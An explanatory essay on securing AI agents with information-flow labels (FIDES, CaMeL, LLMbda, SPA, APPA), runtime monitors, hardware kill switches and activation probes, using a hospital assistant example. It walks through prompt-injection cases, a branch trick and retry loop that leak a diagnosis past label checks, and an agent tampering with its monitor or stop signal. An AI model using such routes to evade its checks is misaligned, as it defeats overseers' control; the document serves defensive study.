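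Labels have an order, from less strict to more strict. {B, C} is stricter than {A, B, C} because it permits fewer readers, while neither {A, B, C} nor {B, C, D} is stricter than the other. The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. For lists of readers, the join is the intersection. Mathematicians call an ordering with such joins a lattice (strictly, a join-semilattice). If the software derives z from x and y, it applies one rule whatever the labels stand for:

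label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

A simpler lattice has only two labels, public and secret, and anything derived from secret data is secret. Another has trusted and untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. A system can track both secrecy and trust by giving each piece of data a pair of labels. In the hospital, a referral letter from outside is untrusted and the psychiatric notes are secret, so a summary of the two is secret and untrusted.

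The labels make two checks possible before a tool runs. A trust check allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it, which blocks prompt injections. A secrecy check allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers. The secrecy check also catches honest mistakes. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to answer some emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who wants the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. After the agent reads both, its reply is labelled with the readers the two emails share, {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without Alex's approval.

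Bhatt and colleagues apply the same intersection before an assistant reads anything. Checking at the point of sending instead lets Alex's agent use Priya's email for Alex's own work, but the restricted text enters the agent's context.

Designers often allow data to go out if it passes either check. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams messages permits a message when only trusted data has influenced the agent, even if some recipients aren't allowed to read the content. This assumes that without an attacker, the user intended the release. But an assistant that had read only a hospital's own records could still send psychiatric notes to the wrong colleague. To prevent this, the hospital has to require both checks.

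### How FIDES hides data from the planner

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. Its central part is the planner, which runs the agent's loop of model queries and tool calls.

FIDES labels the model's output with the join of the labels on everything in the context. This is safe, but once an agent has read one email from a stranger, everything it writes is labelled untrusted, and the trust check blocks even a message that the user asked for.

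FIDES avoids this by hiding data. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the context has, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The context keeps its old label. Suppose a user asks the agent to send the top three emails to a colleague on Slack. The planner makes two calls:

read_emails(number = 3)

send_message(to = colleague, message = #read_emails_0)

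The software replaces #read_emails_0 with the emails just before it sends the message. The planner never reads the emails, so an instruction hidden in one can't change what the planner does.

If the user wants a summary instead, the planner passes the variable to a quarantined model with no tools. This model reads the emails and stores its summary in a new variable, which gets the join of its sources' labels. An instruction hidden in the emails could still corrupt the summary, but it couldn't start a tool call.

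Some tasks require the planner to get information about the hidden data. For example, whether it should create a meeting may depend on whether an email requests one. The planner can query the quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no. The software enforces this restriction by allowing only tokens that fit it as the model generates its answer. FIDES adds the answer's type to the label. The types form their own lattice, with yes-or-no answers at the bottom, choices from a fixed list above them, and free text at the top. A policy can then allow a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but block free text from it.

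An answer's type limits how much information it can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice from n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a choice from eight options carries at most three. An attacker cannot convey an instruction in one bit, though the answer can still be false. But one bit can reveal the whole secret if the question is whether a patient has been treated for depression. Several answers together can also reveal more than one does, since 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million cases (2²⁰). A hospital that used answer types for declassification, the deliberate lowering of a secrecy label, would therefore have to control which questions the planner may ask and how many.

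For the planner, hiding also turns labels from a control on release into a control on reading. With labels alone, the assistant can read the psychiatric notes, and the labels then restrict where its output may go. If the software hides the notes in a variable, the planner can't read them, so they can't influence the wording of its letters as the secret words did in Holtzman and West's stories. The quarantined model can still read the notes, so if the hospital has promised patients that no AI system will process their notes, it has to keep the variable from that model too.

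### What the AgentDojo test measured

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and Slack. It has 97 user tasks, and an attacker plants instructions in the data the agent reads while doing them. In this test, the attacker knew which tools the agent had. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against a basic planner, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with the checks on.

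None succeeded against the basic planner with checks either, so the checks were enough to stop the attacks. Hiding mainly let the agent do more of its work under them, as the task completion rates without an attack show:

| Suite | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner, checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
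| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

Turning on the checks lowered FIDES's task completion rate by 4.5 percentage points in the workspace suite, 9 in travel, 12.5 in banking and 16.2 in Slack. The full system's rates in those suites were 16, 29, 46.3 and 45.7 points below the unprotected basic planner's. Some of the loss came from the model's trouble with variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other failures were unavoidable under the policy. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trust check forbids.

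The result of zero successful attacks is weaker evidence of secrecy than it appears. Costa and colleagues hid only untrusted data, whether or not it was confidential, and relied on policy checks to prevent leaks. They left out the enforced answer types because few AgentDojo tasks needed them. They also labelled a field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels covered every place an attack would appear. A hospital labelling its own data wouldn't know in advance which fields attacks would use.

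GPT-4o and o1 both date from 2024, and AgentDojo has become less informative since then. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models now resist the benchmark's injections without any added defence.

Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. FIDES automatically hides untrusted content from the main model (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). Microsoft lists hiding confidential content among its next steps.

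### What the choice of actions reveals

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking guarantees explicit secrecy. This means that any fixed sequence of actions the agent might carry out must have the same effect on public data whatever the secret data contains. An agent that copies a diagnosis into a public calendar violates explicit secrecy, because a different diagnosis would produce a different entry.

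The definition doesn't cover how the agent chose that sequence. Suppose the assistant reads a patient's notes, then opens the crisis team's rota if they mention a risk of self-harm and the general clinic's rota if they don't. Neither request contains anything from the notes, and each leaves the same entry in the access log whatever the notes say, so both sequences satisfy explicit secrecy. But a receptionist who can see which rota was opened in the log can infer whether the notes mention a risk of self-harm.

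Costa and colleagues accept this gap. The stronger requirement, noninterference, means that changing the secret data makes no difference to what an unauthorised observer sees. They argue that this would be too restrictive for agents, because once a tool that might read secrets had run, the software would have to forbid every tool that might change public data. They also point out that web browsers and other widely used systems enforce only explicit secrecy.

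### The LLMbda calculus

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) are less willing to accept such gaps. They show how an attacker could exploit one in CaMeL, a 2025 system that also separates planning from reading. In CaMeL, a privileged model writes a program from the user's request before seeing any outside data. A quarantined model interprets the data as the program runs, and the software tracks where each value came from and who may receive it.

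CaMeL labels a variable when a program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. It does so only if the program actually takes the branch. Garby and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a bank balance, but it works just as well with a diagnosis:

1. Set p and q to true. Both are public.
2. If the notes record depression, set p to false.
3. If p is true, set q to false.
4. If q is true, email the employer.

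If the patient has depression, step 2 makes p false and secret. The program then skips step 3, so q stays true and public, and the email goes out. If the patient doesn't have depression, p stays true, step 3 makes q false, and no email goes out. The employer learns the diagnosis from whether an email arrives, even though q was labelled public both times. Software that tracks labels only through the steps a program runs can't record the influence of a step the program skipped.

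CaMeL also retries when a program fails, and the retry loop runs outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of it, and an attacker who can cause repeated retries can extract the whole secret. Garby and colleagues object that FIDES's deliberate exceptions are hard to audit, because a reviewer looking at a single run can't tell an intended release from a leak.

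LLMbda is a small programming language for writing agents. Every value in it carries a label, and so does the conversation with the model. The software also keeps a label for the decisions that led to the current step. If a branch that depends on a secret would add a message to a public conversation, the program stops. Relabelling the conversation as secret wouldn't be enough, because the conversation would still be public in a run that skipped the branch.

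Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including agents that generate code and run it. Because a language model's output is partly random, the theorem concerns probabilities. Take two starting states that differ only in secrets. What an unauthorised observer sees may differ between them only because some runs stop or never finish. If d₁ and d₂ are the probabilities of not finishing, the two distributions of what the observer sees satisfy

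statistical distance ≤ (d₁ + d₂) ÷ 2

With failure rates of 2% and 4%, for example, the distance can be at most 0.03. A computer has checked the proof, which covers the program that calls the model, not just a mathematical description of it. The proof assumes that the labels are right and that every sensitive tool checks them, but it assumes nothing about how the model behaves. It also treats all tools and data sources as part of the program, which Garby and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation.

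LLMbda still has to let some untrusted data through, or an agent could never pay a bill that arrived in a file. A programmer or the planning model can mark a value as trusted with an "endorse" command, which an auditor can find in the code. The researchers prove that the command can't be used to leak secrets, though it lets an attacker's data influence what the agent does.

An agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks in tests on AgentDojo's banking suite with three models. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the tasks when there was no attack. These attacks try to make an agent misuse the bank's tools, so the evidence that LLMbda keeps data secret comes from the proof rather than these tests.

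### When strict labels block ordinary work

CaMeL and *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, August 2026) both show how large the drawbacks of strict checks can be. SPA's planner writes a complete plan in a small language with only six kinds of step. The software checks the labels along every branch before running any of the plan, and rejects the whole plan if one tool call breaks a rule. If a message to the user contains a forbidden item, SPA blanks it out and delivers the rest. The trick with p and q doesn't work in SPA, because a plan can't use a value outside the branch that created it. SPA also gives the planner no second attempt after a rejection, so there is no retry loop to exploit.

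The table shows the share of tasks each system completed when not under attack. The CaMeL figures come from Garby and colleagues, who reran it with newer models.

| System and test | Model | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo banking | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo banking | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| SPA, all of AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 nano | 53.0% | 29.0% |
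| SPA, tasks split over several requests | GPT-5.4 nano | 62.5% | 35.3% |

The number of completed tasks fell by close to half in both systems. SPA's checks rejected about 53% of the plans in the AgentDojo runs, usually because a plan used untrusted data in an action that required trusted data. Successful attacks fell from 0.4% to zero in 949 runs. That gain is small compared with the loss in completed tasks, but the attack rate was already so low that the test could hardly have shown a larger gain.

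An agent can recover some of the lost work by asking a person. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, which extends FIDES by telling the planner about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 human approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, against 36.8 for FIDES, and completed nearly as many tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions, but then has to notice anything malicious in it. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for secrets because they judged that releasing private information depends too much on the situation, so the user has to approve each release separately.

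When APPA blocks a call, it looks for a permitted way to continue. It can tell the agent to complete a missing step, ask an authority to approve that exact call, or run an approved program that removes the sensitive parts. It can also move a risky read into a child branch, which is a temporary copy of the agent's context. The child starts with its parent's label, reads the data and returns only an answer in a format fixed beforehand. For a referral letter, the format could be a yes or no for urgency and one of six clinics. APPA then discards the child's context, and the letter never enters the parent's context. The child could still return a false answer, and a secret answer remains secret even in the fixed format. The hospital has to decide separately whether to trust the answer and who may see it.

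Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three 2026 models on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios that includes approvals and required sequences of steps. APPA completed 88% to 90% of runs with each model, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell to 35% when they removed the suggested remedies and to 56.5% when they removed child branches instead. No attack succeeded in either case, so in this test the two features made the agent more useful without weakening its security.

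Two versions of FIDES completed 36% to 46% of the Bench-Corp runs, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35%. The policies that Kravchenko and colleagues gave FIDES left out many of the rules the scenarios tested, such as who exactly may receive a document, so these results aren't a fair measure of it. In 720 runs on AgentThreatBench, which other developers created, APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7% of the tasks, and again no attack succeeded. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, both versions of FIDES completed more tasks than APPA, though some attacks on them succeeded.

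Other designs try to make the labels less strict. *GIF* (2026) estimates how much each labelled token influenced an action, then shows the most influential passages to a language model that allows or denies the action. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model compares the agent's proposed output with the protected records and clears the output only if their meanings are unrelated. Both approaches could release a harmless appointment date that a strict join would hold back. But they rely on a model to recognise a leak, and Fairoze and colleagues found statistical traces of secrets in answers that looked harmless.

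### Data that arrives without a label

Companies connect agents to many tools whose developers never thought about labels. Microsoft's Agent Framework treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, the least strict label possible. If a hospital connected a new tool for psychiatric notes and forgot to label it, the secrecy check would let the notes go anywhere. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be stricter, and it also suggests inferring labels from what is known about a tool. Results from a tool that reaches the open internet would be untrusted, and results from one that requires a login would be private.

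APPA marks unlabelled data as "unknown", which is neither trusted nor untrusted. The agent can keep working with the data until a check needs the missing label. A program approved by the organisation can then assign one, within limits set in advance. If there is no such program, APPA blocks the call. This lets a hospital start using the system before it has labelled every tool, but the protection depends on how well the program assigns labels.

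Under APPA, tool developers also declare what kind of data a call will bring in. Bench-Corp has a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A check based only on the agent's current label would allow the call, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. APPA adds the declared label before checking, so it blocks the email. It checks again when the result comes back, in case the declaration was wrong, but by then an email would already have gone out.

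In SPA, the organisation sets the labels and policies for each tool, and a plan fails if it retrieves a stored item with no label. CaMeL depends on a separate policy for each tool, so according to Girrens and Wang its security is only as complete as those policies. A system can also lose a label. Garby and colleagues found that an untrusted value became trusted when a CaMeL program inserted it into a longer piece of text.

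### Labels in an agent's memory

A label also has to stay attached to data that an agent stores and uses later. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice, which contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. If the agent saved the number without its label, nothing marks the number as untrusted, and the payment goes to the attacker. Confidential data can leak in the same way if an agent saves a summary of psychiatric notes without the list of people who may read it.

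SPA stores the value, its label and a short description separately. When the user makes a later request, the planner receives only the descriptions, such as "invoice details", and can include a step that retrieves the item. The software fetches the value while the plan is running and restores its original label. An instruction hidden in the invoice therefore never reaches the planner, and the account number is still labelled untrusted in the later request. APPA, by contrast, tracks labels through one piece of work and its branches. Its persistent log records which actions the agent has completed but doesn't record where stored data came from.

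Girrens and Wang tested this by splitting each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five requests. With the checks on, the agent retrieved the right item in 89.9% of the cases where an earlier request had stored it, or 73.4% if cases where nothing had been stored count as failures. With the checks off, hiding the stored values from the planner lowered task completion slightly, from 65.9% to 62.5%.

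Attacks succeeded in only 0.2% of runs with the checks on, and the benchmark counted two attacks as successful even though SPA had rejected the plans. But attacks also succeeded in only 0.6% of runs when there were no checks and the planner could see every stored value. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that AgentDojo hardly tests delayed injections, because its attacks are designed to take effect as soon as an agent reads them. It is therefore still unclear how well SPA would resist an injection planted specifically to affect a later request.

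## Which rules a halting monitor can enforce

When a label check blocks a tool call, systems such as APPA let the agent look for another way to finish its task. A stricter design uses a monitor to stop the whole system at the first forbidden step. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls such a monitor a tripwire. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, a tripwire tests a system without its knowledge and shuts it down if its behaviour, abilities or content cross a set boundary.

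Even a fast, reliable monitor cannot enforce some rules, because a single run of the system never contains the evidence that they were broken.

### What a single run can show

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limit for monitors that follow the steps of one run and end it when the next step would break the rule. Reference monitors and firewalls belong to this class. Such a monitor has information about what the system has done so far and is about to do, but not about what it will do later or would have done with different data. Schneider showed that it can enforce a rule only if three conditions hold:

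1. The rule judges each run alone. A set of runs obeys the rule exactly when every run in the set does.
2. Later steps cannot repair a violation. If a finite run breaks the rule, so does every continuation of it. The system might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a violation through in the hope that the agent will put it right.
3. Every violation shows up after finitely many steps, because the monitor has to act at some definite moment.

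Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, a technical term that covers harmless rules as well as important ones. If G is the set of permitted runs and σ[..i] is the first i steps of a run σ, then G is a safety property when:

if σ is not in G, there is an i such that no continuation of σ[..i] is in G

Access control is a safety property because each violation is an attempt to perform a forbidden operation. The rule "Every patient who writes must eventually get a reply" is not a safety property, because the reply could still come no matter how long a patient has waited. No finite run can therefore prove that the assistant has broken the rule.

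### An automaton for the psychiatric notes

Suppose the hospital's rule is that the assistant may send no external message after it has read the psychiatric notes. This is a safety property, and the monitor has to remember only whether the assistant has opened the notes. Schneider describes such monitors as security automata, each consisting of a set of states and the moves allowed between them:

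| Current state | Assistant opens the notes | Assistant sends an external message | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes unread (start) | change to "notes read" | allow | allow |
| Notes read | allow | halt | allow |

A psychiatrist might ask the assistant to confirm an appointment with the patient's family doctor and then write to the patient's employer. The monitor would handle the run like this:

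| Step | State before the step | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the appointments | notes unread | allow |
| 2. Email the date to the family doctor | notes unread | allow |
| 3. Open the psychiatric notes | notes unread | allow, change to "notes read" |
| 4. Draft a letter to the employer | notes read | allow |
| 5. Email the letter | notes read | halt before sending |

Steps 2 and 5 use the same email tool. A permission to use that tool would cover both, so the monitor needs the history of the run to treat them differently.

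The automaton also depends on how opening and sending are defined. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find, and that the definition must include them all. An assistant could send text out in a calendar invitation, a web address it requests or a file it saves to a shared folder. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which replays recorded agent runs against formal rules, finds that the value of this kind of monitoring depends as much on what the record contains as on what the rule language can express. Rules that draw finer distinctions may also rely on parts of the record that an attacker can write.

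Recent agent monitors build on Schneider's theory. *VIGIL* (2026) records a run as a list of typed events and turns each decision into one question for a logic solver, so it can enforce rules about the order of events across the whole run. Many monitors cover less of the run. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, considers runtime monitors the most practical option but finds that they guarantee only the next step or a short stretch of steps. Some rules also need more memory. For example, to limit the assistant to 20 patients a day, a monitor has to remember which patients it has already counted. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) examines the limits of what monitors can enforce on agents that call tools, including when the monitor has finite memory.

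### Why influence doesn't show in one run

"The notes must not influence the letter" sounds like a small change to the rule, but no automaton of this kind can enforce it exactly. The requirement is a case of noninterference. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) gives the classical definition, which compares any two runs, σ₁ and σ₂:

if public inputs(σ₁) = public inputs(σ₂), then public outputs(σ₁) = public outputs(σ₂)

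Suppose an employer asks for a meeting with a patient who is free on both Tuesday and Thursday:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's request | propose a day | propose a day |
| Psychiatric notes | record depression | record no illness |
| Assistant's letter | offers Thursday | offers Tuesday |

Neither letter contains anything from the notes, but because the letters offer different days, an employer who knows the pattern can infer the diagnosis from the day. During run 1, a monitor can inspect both the notes and the letter, but it cannot determine that the letter would have offered Tuesday if the notes had been different.

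*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) gives a short proof for a related class of rules for agents, which compare outputs between runs. A single run always satisfies such a rule, because its outputs equal themselves. If a monitor could judge the rule one run at a time, any two runs would be acceptable together, but runs 1 and 2 are not. The paper concludes that a monitor limited to one run must either miss some violations or raise false alarms.

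Language models complicate the definition because their output is partly random. A model that picked the day by tossing a coin would break the classical rule without revealing anything. A looser version, generalized noninterference, requires only that any public behaviour be possible whatever the secret is. A model that offers Thursday in 90% of runs when the notes record depression and in 10% when they don't would meet this requirement, because both days are always possible, but its choice would still be strong evidence of what the notes say. Garby and colleagues therefore compare probabilities in the LLMbda calculus.

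A halting monitor leaves some runs unfinished, and an unfinished run can also leak information. If the monitor halts the assistant only when a draft mentions depression, an employer who knows this can infer from a missing letter that the draft may have mentioned it. The automaton above avoids this because it halts the assistant whatever the notes contain.

A system could also compare several runs. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) describes monitors that construct some of the runs they need instead of waiting for them to occur. This helps with rules that require a matching run to exist. A monitor that only waits can never report a violation of such a rule, because the match might still occur. A hospital could run the assistant a second time with dummy notes and compare the letters. Since the output is partly random, the hospital would need many repetitions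 to distinguish the notes' influence from chance.

### Enforcing a stricter rule

Designers usually replace noninterference with a safety property strict enough to guarantee it. The automaton for the psychiatric notes enforces such a property for external messages. The notes cannot affect messages the assistant sends before opening them, and the assistant cannot send any afterwards. With this monitor, the employer receives nothing in run 1 or run 2.

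The stricter rule also blocks harmless work. Once the assistant has opened the notes, it can't send a reminder with fixed wording, or a referral that the psychiatrist has written and approved. If the psychiatrist keeps one session open all day and the assistant reads one patient's notes at nine o'clock, it can't send external mail about any other patient until evening. Schneider points out that, in the extreme case, a rule that forbids every run guarantees any safety property but leaves the system useless.

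The hospital could recover some of this work by letting the automaton return to "notes unread" when software clears the assistant's context and deletes anything it has saved since opening the notes. The assistant could then send the reminder, but it still couldn't write a referral based on the notes unless the hospital made a deliberate exception.

Tracking labels is less strict because it blocks only messages derived from the notes. *Local Allow, Global Deny* describes label tracking as a safe approximation, with some false alarms, for data that flows from a labelled source to an output. Like explicit secrecy, label tracking does not cover the data's influence on which actions are chosen.

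### Suppressing and inserting actions

Edit automata are monitors that can suppress or insert actions as well as halt a system. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) requires them to be sound, meaning that everything they output obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that they preserve the effect of runs that already obey the rule.

Suppose every letter to an outside organisation must have an entry in the patient's audit log, and the assistant sends the letter before it writes the entry. The run breaks the rule after the letter and obeys it again after the entry, so the rule is not a safety property. A monitor that can only halt must block the letter or risk the run ending before the entry exists. An edit automaton can hold the letter, report to the assistant that the letter was sent, and release it together with the entry once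 the assistant writes one. Databases do the same when they make a group of changes visible only after all of them are ready.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce a class of rules called infinite renewal properties, provided that a computer can decide whether each finite run is valid and that doing nothing is permitted. Under such a rule, an endless run is valid exactly when it keeps returning to a point at which everything so far obeys the rule. The class includes all safety properties, but not "The assistant must eventually close every record it opens", because an assistant could always open a new record before closing the last one. Each record would eventually be closed, but at least one would always be open, so the monitor could never release the assistant's work.

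Holding an action back fails when the assistant needs a real response from outside. If the assistant emails a clinic and waits for an answer, the clinic can't reply while the monitor holds the email back. Actions that depend on the time may have a different effect if the monitor releases them late. The monitor may also be unable to insert an action, for example because it lacks a secret key.

An edit automaton follows only one run, so it can't enforce noninterference exactly either. But it can make a stricter rule less disruptive. A hospital's monitor could discard the assistant's letter and insert a standard one filled in from the appointment system. The notes then couldn't affect the wording, though they might still affect whether the assistant tries to send a letter.

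### Steps a monitor can prevent and steps it can only observe

Some safety properties cannot be enforced by halting. If the assistant must answer every patient within three days, each violation occurs at a definite moment, but the step that breaks the rule is the passing of time, which continues after the monitor halts the assistant.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turns this observation into an exact test. It divides steps into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and ones the monitor can only observe. One example rule bans logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this rule because it only has to prevent the login, not the failure or the passage of time. Another rule requires a delivery within three time units of a request. A monitor can't enforce this rule because the violation is caused by a clock tick,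 which it can't prevent.

A halting monitor can enforce a rule only if every run that breaks the rule includes a controllable step that makes compliance impossible, however the run continues. A computer must also be able to decide whether any finite run could be the start of a permitted one, and the empty run must be permitted. Basin and colleagues prove that these conditions are necessary and sufficient. For rules written as finite automata, a program can check enforceability in advance, although the check can require a great deal of computation for complicated rules.

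The same distinction applies inside a language model. Suppose the hospital's rule is that the model must not process psychiatric notes, and a monitor tries to enforce it by reading the model's activations. By the time the activations show the notes, the model has already processed at least part of them, so even a monitor with perfect detection could not prevent the violation.

The monitor can enforce a different rule, that no output may leave after the activations show the notes. This works like the ban on logins after a failure. A language model computes in a series of layers and runs through them again for each token, so there are several points at which software could intervene:

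| Step | Can a monitor prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Software puts the notes into the context | yes, by checking before retrieval |
| The model computes the layers that the monitor has just read | no, the computation is finished |
| The model computes later layers or the next token | yes, if the software running the model waits for the monitor |
| The assistant calls a tool | yes, if the tool waits for the monitor |
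| The user reads words already on the screen | no |

The hospital can therefore enforce its original rule only before the notes enter the context.

### Making the halt work

Schneider's result assumes that the monitor decides before a step takes effect. If it reads the agent's log a second later, it can't stop an email that has already been sent. Each tool therefore has to wait for the monitor's decision. Checking before each action causes some delay, but it can also help the agent complete its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested short Python checks of a tool's inputs and the database's state before each action. These checks could raise the share of benchmark tasks completed, because they blocked unnoticed data errors that would have left the agent unable to recover the task.

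The system also has to fail closed, meaning it stops if the monitor crashes or the connection to it breaks. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a hardware version, intended mainly for stolen or diverted AI chips. Each chip would have thousands of small circuits, each holding an allowance that starts at zero when the power comes on. A signed licence raises the allowance, each authorised operation lowers it by one, and the circuit blocks essential parts of the chip when the allowance is zero. The chip therefore doesn't need an "off" signal, which someone could block. Each licence is tied to a new random number from the circuit, so nobody can reuse it.

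The drawback is that a network fault can stop legitimate work. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to give operators time to restore the connection, but a chip with such a licence could keep running for days after someone decides to stop it. A hospital could apply the idea in software by making its tools get fresh approval from the monitor for every call. A broken connection would then stop the assistant at once, so staff would need another way to reach urgent records.

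Halting can leave work in a bad state. One of Schneider's automata limits what a seller may do after a customer pays, but the seller can still stop without delivering anything, because no safety property can guarantee delivery. In the hospital, a monitor might halt the assistant after it has cancelled an old appointment and before it has booked the new one. If the hospital controls the appointment system, it can avoid this by holding back both changes until they are complete. Undoing changes afterwards is less dependable. Basin and colleagues consider a rule that a system must reverse its earlier steps after a failure before it continues. A monitor can't enforce this rule if it can observe failures but not prevent them, since another failure may occur halfway through the reversal.

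Finally, a halting monitor must be tamper-proof, like Anderson's reference monitor, and so must its stop signal. An agent with broad rights on the computer that runs its monitor might be able to change the automaton's state or block the signal. One remedy is to cut off an external resource the agent needs. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that targets the resources agents depend on.

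A design from Princeton University puts the control in the processor instead. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and two colleagues, 2026) proposes circuits that restrict the chip's memory system and that software cannot access. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting a single memory resource to an eighth, or making one part of the memory eight times slower to respond, reduced the speed of language-model work by up to 80%. The restriction switches on in one clock cycle. In the circuits the team tracked over time, the new speed settled within about 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. The paper gives 80,000 cycles as about 50 milliseconds, but at its stated clock speed of 1,410 MHz they take about 57 microseconds.

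Ma and Forzani prefer slowing the model over shutting it down completely, because a shutdown would also stop unrelated work on the chip and create a single point of failure. Slowing the model gives people time to investigate when they are unsure whether it is doing anything wrong. But it does not enforce the hospital's rule, because a model running at a fifth of its normal speed can still send the letter.

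*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a related Princeton thesis, describes a circuit that can disable computation as well as slow it. A trusted monitor outside the chip sends the signal, and the circuit checks it with a secret key and a counter that rejects repeated signals. The check takes about 1,376 cycles, or roughly a microsecond at the A100's clock speed. Forzani implemented and verified the design on two GPU platforms.

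Neither circuit can distinguish psychiatric notes from appointment dates, so both need a separate trigger. Ma and Forzani require this trigger to be as well protected as the circuit, either by running the detection on the chip too or by having the chip verify a cryptographic signal from a trusted authority. A hospital that rents a model from a provider usually doesn't control the chip or the software running the model, but it does control its own record system and mail server. If these systems reject every request from the assistant after a halt, the model may continue to produce text but can't fetch more records or send a letter through them.

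## Monitors that read a model's internal activations

Before software can halt the hospital's assistant, a monitor has to detect that the assistant is handling psychiatric material. A text filter checks the model's input and output for such material, while an activation monitor checks the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. An activation monitor usually uses a probe, a small classifier that takes in activations and returns a score for one property, such as whether the text concerns psychiatric treatment. A probe adds very little computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

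### Building a probe

A developer starts by collecting examples that have the property and examples that don't. For the hospital, these could be extracts from psychiatric notes and from discharge records. The probe will learn any difference that separates the two sets. If every psychiatric note begins with the same heading, the probe may learn the heading. The second set should therefore include difficult cases, such as a discharge record that mentions an antidepressant.

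The developer then runs each example through the model and records the activations at one or more layers. Training finds a weight for each of a token's activations, plus a constant, so that psychiatric notes get high scores and other records get low ones. The model's own parameters stay the same. For a token with activations x₁ to x_d, a linear probe computes:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

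The score z can be any number, and the second formula converts it into an estimated probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values 0.5, −1 and 2, and training had produced the weights 1, 0.5 and 1.5 and the constant −2. Then:

z = (1 × 0.5) + (0.5 × −1) + (1.5 × 2) − 2 = 1

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73

The software repeats this for every token, combines the results into one score for the text, and compares that score with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the software can halt the model, refuse the request, or send the case to a slower and more accurate monitor or to a person. Gao (2026) argues in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a property a probe can find in activations is not yet a valid alarm, so a good laboratory score is only a first step.

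### From token scores to one decision

The simplest way to combine the scores is to take their mean. Another is to take the maximum, the score of the single highest token. A moving average goes through the text in order and gives recent tokens the most weight. In a common version, each new average is half the current token's score plus half the previous average, and the monitor uses the highest average it reaches:

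m_t = 0.5 × z_t + 0.5 × m_(t−1)

An attention-based probe learns a second set of weights, which determine how much each token counts. If a_t is the importance it calculates for token t, the combined score is:

(a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + a_n z_n) ÷ (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_n)

Suppose a probe gives most tokens a score of −2 and a few a score of 4, and the threshold is 2. The attention-based probe then counts each high-scoring token about 7.4 times as much as the others.

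| Text | Mean | Maximum | Highest moving average | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens, three high scores in a row | 0.25 | 4 | 3.28 | 2.90 |
| 8 tokens, one high score | −1.25 | 4 | 1.13 | 1.08 |
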